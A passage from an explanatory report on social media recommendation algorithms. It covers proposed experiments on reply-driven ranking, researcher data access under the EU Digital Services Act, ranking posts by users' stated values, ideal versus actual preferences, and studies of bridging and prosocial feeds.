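| Ranker does not | 18.5 | 18 |

The estimate of the loop is the difference between the two differences:

(24 − 20) − (18.5 − 18) = 3.5 posts per 100

An estimate near zero with a narrow margin of error would count against the theory, provided that the extra posts had led people to object more often. If both rows instead showed a lasting increase of four posts, the ranker would be learning from the extra posts in another way, such as through clicks or viewing time. If people didn't object more often, the theory's assumption that conflicting posts provoke objections would fail.

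The experiment could also test the rival explanation, that the ranker reflects the tastes of the most active users. For another group, the ranker would keep each person's reply history but give predicted replies much less weight. If the most active users' replies are responsible, conflicting posts should become rarer in this group, even for people who never reply. Removing a person's own replies should make little difference.

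The main obstacle is that replies are rare. At the rough rate of 0.2% of views in the X audit, 70 extra posts would produce only 0.14 extra replies per person, so most people would never trigger the loop. A study would need about 50,000 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and only the platform could run one that large. Among people who reply to 5% of conflicting posts, the extra posts would produce three or four replies each. If the effect in that group were 0.2 standard deviations, about 3,100 people would be enough.

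An outside team could try a weaker version with a browser extension that adds posts to people's X feeds. X records any replies to those posts. The extension also receives X's original feed before changing it, so researchers could check whether the original feeds came to contain more posts like the added ones. Piccardi and colleagues added about 11 hostile posts a day to some people's feeds for a week. If they kept the original feeds, part of the answer may already be in their data. They couldn't have stopped X from learning from replies, but a later team could ask a random half of its participants not to reply to any posts during the study.

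### Getting data from the platforms

Researchers in the European Union no longer depend entirely on browser extensions and volunteers for data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, lets researchers ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers vetted by national regulators can also request data that isn't public.

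The detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. Researchers may request, for example, the data behind recommendations and the results of platforms' tests of new features. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

Access to platform data could fix several of the problems with outside audits. Logs of the candidate posts for each user would provide a baseline for strangers' posts. View counts would separate engagement from exposure, and records over several months would show whether a feed changed before or after the user's replies did. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that auditors will need large-scale data of this kind even if platforms publish their code.

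The law entitles researchers to data but doesn't let them order a platform to run an experiment. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or mental health, so a repeat of the X audit would probably have to study European users. Platforms don't always comply. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. If X tested its 2026 changes to the reply weight on a random group of European users before introducing them, the results would be among the most useful data a vetted researcher could request.

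## Does ranking by stated values serve users better?

A company can try ranking posts by its users' stated values without first finding out why its current feed conflicts with them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a ranker for posts from X, and people could usually recognise its feeds, but the researchers didn't test whether people preferred them. The best evidence that users feel better off when recommendations don't just follow their clicks comes from an experiment with news articles. In that experiment, researchers asked people what they would ideally want to read rather than what they value in general.

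### From 19 values to one score

The user gives each of Schwartz's 19 values a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, with the errors described earlier. The ranker then calculates:

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's score on that value)

In an invented example, Nadia sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and dominance to −1, and leaves the other 16 values at 0.

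| Post | Caring | Achievement | Dominance | Score for Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man cooks for a sick neighbour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A nurse thanks her family after passing her exams | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A football result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A manager boasts of crushing a rival firm | 0 | 4 | 5 | −3 |

The nurse's post ranks near the top because it expresses two values Nadia wants. Posts with the same score stay in X's original order.

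A post that mocks tradition scores 0 for tradition, the same as a football result, so a traditionalist can't use the tradition slider to rank the mocking post below the football result. The formula also can't handle conditions, such as wanting posts about societal security only when they are political.

Ranking by stated values favours earnest posts. When participants could set all 19 weights, their feeds came to express more of all four clusters of values, including self-enhancement, because posts with strong values displaced posts with hardly any. Someone who likes puns and match reports could see far fewer of them. That would be a real loss, since the 2023 audit of Twitter suggested that engagement is a fair guide to what people want outside politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect companies to combine value scores with engagement rather than stop using engagement.

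### Recognising a feed and preferring it

In March 2025, the researchers gave 141 US users of X the values questionnaire and then showed them unlabeled pairs of feeds side by side. Both feeds in a pair drew on the same pool of about 270 posts from the participant's own For You feed. One showed the top 20 in X's order, and the other showed the 20 posts that most strongly expressed a value the participant had rated highly. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. The rate was about 90% for caring but 47% for interpersonal conformity, which is no better than guessing.

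In July, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials when they had moved one slider and in 61.5% when they had moved several. Once they had moved several, moving more made little difference to how often they recognised it.

Guessing would be right half the time, so these figures overstate how often people recognised a feed. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise a feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment, 45% with one slider and 23% with several. The last figure is the most relevant to a real product because most people hold several values at once.

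People may also recognise a feed that reflects their stated values without wanting to use it. A man who asks for more posts about achievement may easily identify the feed full of job promotions and marathon times, but tire of it by the tenth post. Participants used the system in a single session, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such feeds over X's own.

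The sliders probably capture what people want from a feed better than the questionnaire does. The two correlate only loosely (0.39 on average), so a company that ranked posts by questionnaire answers alone would often promote values that users hold but don't want to read about.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also conclude that current rankers don't reflect the values users want to see, citing the correlation of 0.06 between X's order and the order produced by the sliders. But that figure means the two orders are nearly unrelated, not opposed, and it covers only posts that X's ranker had already selected. Suppose X chose 200 posts out of 2,000 because they suited Nadia, then put the newest first. The correlation within those 200 could be close to zero even though X had served her well. To test the claim, researchers would also need the 1,800 posts that X left out.

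### What people wish they wanted

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) measured how people felt about the recommendations they received. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models to predict both preferences. A new group of 6,488 people reacted to 42 of the articles, and each person then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned people to get the article the models predicted they would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one.

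The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Typically, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. If the three groups were about equal in size, the choice of model made no difference for roughly two people in five, because both models made the same recommendation.

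| Outcome (ratings from 1 to 7 unless marked) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. People given their ideal article were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service. The theory of two selves predicts this pattern, in which a ranker can attract more clicks while leaving people feeling worse off.

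But the benefits may be smaller in practice. Of the people offered their ideal article, 60% preferred the alternative, an article drawn at random from the ten. On a real platform, they would have skipped their ideal article and gained nothing. People may also report that finance tips made them better off because such tips are supposed to, whether or not they follow them. The difference in people's intention to return was only 0.18 points, measured after they had read a single article.

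Kim and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in how young adults choose news. Each person had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

The study defined a conflict broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post and then gave that type one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a single click could count as a conflict even for a person with no strong preference.

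In interviews, 20 participants who showed a conflict arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top and found the result more satisfying than a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement. The comparison was biased towards their own feeds, because they had just made them and the engagement feed wasn't personalised. The results show what these young adults think a good feed should contain, which may differ from what they would regularly read.

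### Asking in plain language

Several companies now let users describe in words what they want to see. In February 2026, Meta introduced Dear Algo on Threads, its rival to X (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). A user writes a post that begins "dear algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as fewer posts about a TV show they haven't caught up on. Social Media Today described a similar test at YouTube and reported that X was using its chatbot Grok to help users refine their interests.

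Plain-language requests could solve some of the problems with sliders, because users can state conditions and don't have to know what "interpersonal conformity" means. However, Small (2026) reports in *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature* that each Dear Algo request changes the feed for only three days. That is long enough for a basketball final, but someone whose priority is caring for others would have to keep repeating the request. Such tools mostly collect temporary requests about topics, so they don't yet test ranking by values.

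There is little public evidence about how well any of these tools work. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* describes an experiment that compared three ways of asking people to describe a feed: with little guidance, with written guidance, or in a conversation with an AI interviewer. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which tests TikTok's "not interested" button, keyword filters and refresh option, notes that the effectiveness of even these simpler controls is not fully understood.

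European law requires large platforms to give users some control over recommendations, and auditors check that they do. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed the auditors' reports. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Meta's confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. A control could pass both checks without giving users the feed they want.

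### Would such feeds narrow what people see?

If people can turn down the values they dislike, they may stop seeing posts from anyone who thinks differently. The simulated feed in the Twitter audit, which ranked tweets by users' own answers, contained fewer tweets from their political opponents.

The feeds that young adults made for fictional people contained about as wide a mix of political sources as the engagement feed. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts and participants could hardly have built a very one-sided feed without discarding many of them. People may also favour variety in principle but reject most examples of it, and these participants were deciding what a feed should contain, whereas the Twitter users were saying whether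 they wanted more tweets like the one they were shown.

Ranking by values may narrow political views less than ranking by agreement would. A high weight on caring could promote appeals for both refugees and victims of crime, written by people who might vote for different parties. But a user who set universal concern to 1 and tradition to −1 would probably get a left-leaning feed.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that narrowing is a risk and suggest two remedies. A platform could limit how far a user's settings can move a value from its normal range in other users' feeds. For example, if the average score for tradition were between 0.1 and 0.9 points per post in 90% of feeds, a user who set tradition to −1 would still get a feed that averaged at least 0.1. The platform could also add posts that express values the user has turned down but that a wide range of people appreciate.

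They have not tested either remedy in their experiments, and both would sometimes show users posts they had asked not to see. A platform that adopts them has decided that users' wishes, even considered ones, are not the only test of a good feed.

### Judging a feed by its effects on society

Bernstein and colleagues argue that current rankers mostly serve individual enjoyment and choice, and that platforms should also rank for goals such as mutual respect, mental health or support for democracy. A feed that ridicules the other party may make a man more hostile to his neighbours even if he enjoys it, says yes to every post in it and never regrets the time. His neighbours then bear part of the harm, which no survey of his own preferences will record.

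One proposal is to borrow definitions from social science. Researchers choose an established measure, such as a survey scale of support for political violence, and turn it into instructions for a language model. They check the model's labels against labels from trained people, then add the model's labels to the ranking formula. Jia and colleagues, whose work the proposal draws on, did this with eight antidemocratic attitudes. In online experiments with US partisans, the resulting feeds reduced hostility between parties compared with engagement-based feeds.

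The obvious difficulty is who should choose the goals. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that a single chief executive should, and give examples of good intentions that went wrong. When Facebook promoted conversation between friends, misinformation spread further. Demoting dubious sources may silence outlets that part of the population trusts. Engagement ranking can also help members of marginalised groups find one another, although it can help people who harass them too.

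One compromise is to let users choose a "prodemocratic" feed. This protects their freedom, but the people most hostile to their opponents may be the least likely to choose it.

An experiment in 2026 compared some of these goals directly. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes how Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote up, vote down or ignore 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs about the topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers ranked the posts in one of five ways:

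- at random
- by engagement, counting votes of any kind
- by personalised engagement, meaning approval from the reader's own political side
- by bridging, meaning approval from both sides
- by "intelligence", meaning how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

The invented figures below show how three of these methods differ. The bridging score here is the lower of the two sides' approval rates, which is one simple way to reward agreement.

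| Post | Votes of any kind | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks conservatives | 63% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Mocks liberals | 57% | 4% | 56% | 4% |
| Proposes a compromise | 44% | 36% | 34% | 34% |

Engagement ranking puts the post mocking conservatives first for everyone, because engagement from people who hate it also counts. Personalised ranking puts the post that mocks the other side first for each group. Of the three methods, only bridging-based ranking puts the compromise post first.

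In the experiment, people given the personalised feeds rated the posts as more insightful, but their beliefs became more polarised and less accurate than with any other method. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy, mainly on factual questions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) stresses that support for both methods was only partial and that neither was best on every topic.

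The researchers present the result as a warning about engagement, but it also applies to stated preferences. Their personalised feeds showed people what their own side had voted up, rather than rewarding angry replies or idle scrolling. That is closer to asking people what they like than to recording what they can't resist. Readers valued the posts but still ended up with less accurate beliefs. However, each feed contained only three posts, and the experiment measured beliefs immediately afterwards.

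Field experiments suggest whether users would tolerate feeds designed to benefit society. In the Bluesky experiment, researchers also tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that after the election, people with this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. The researchers had not asked them what they valued, so a feed can please people more than engagement ranking does without using their stated values. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may be unusually glad to see less hostility.

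The five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested on Facebook, Reddit and X had more mixed results. Adding reliable news to people's feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations, but worsened people's experiences on the platforms by 0.068. A ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much (0.042) without significantly worsening people's experiences. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect on hostility. None of the rankers had a clear effect on well-being.

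Across the five rankers, people spent an average of about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's claim of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". He speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the altered feeds a relief. The changes are small enough for a company to accept, and they lasted through a six-month experiment. Keeping users matters because, as Burton's co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says, a feed that improves discussion has little value if its users go elsewhere.
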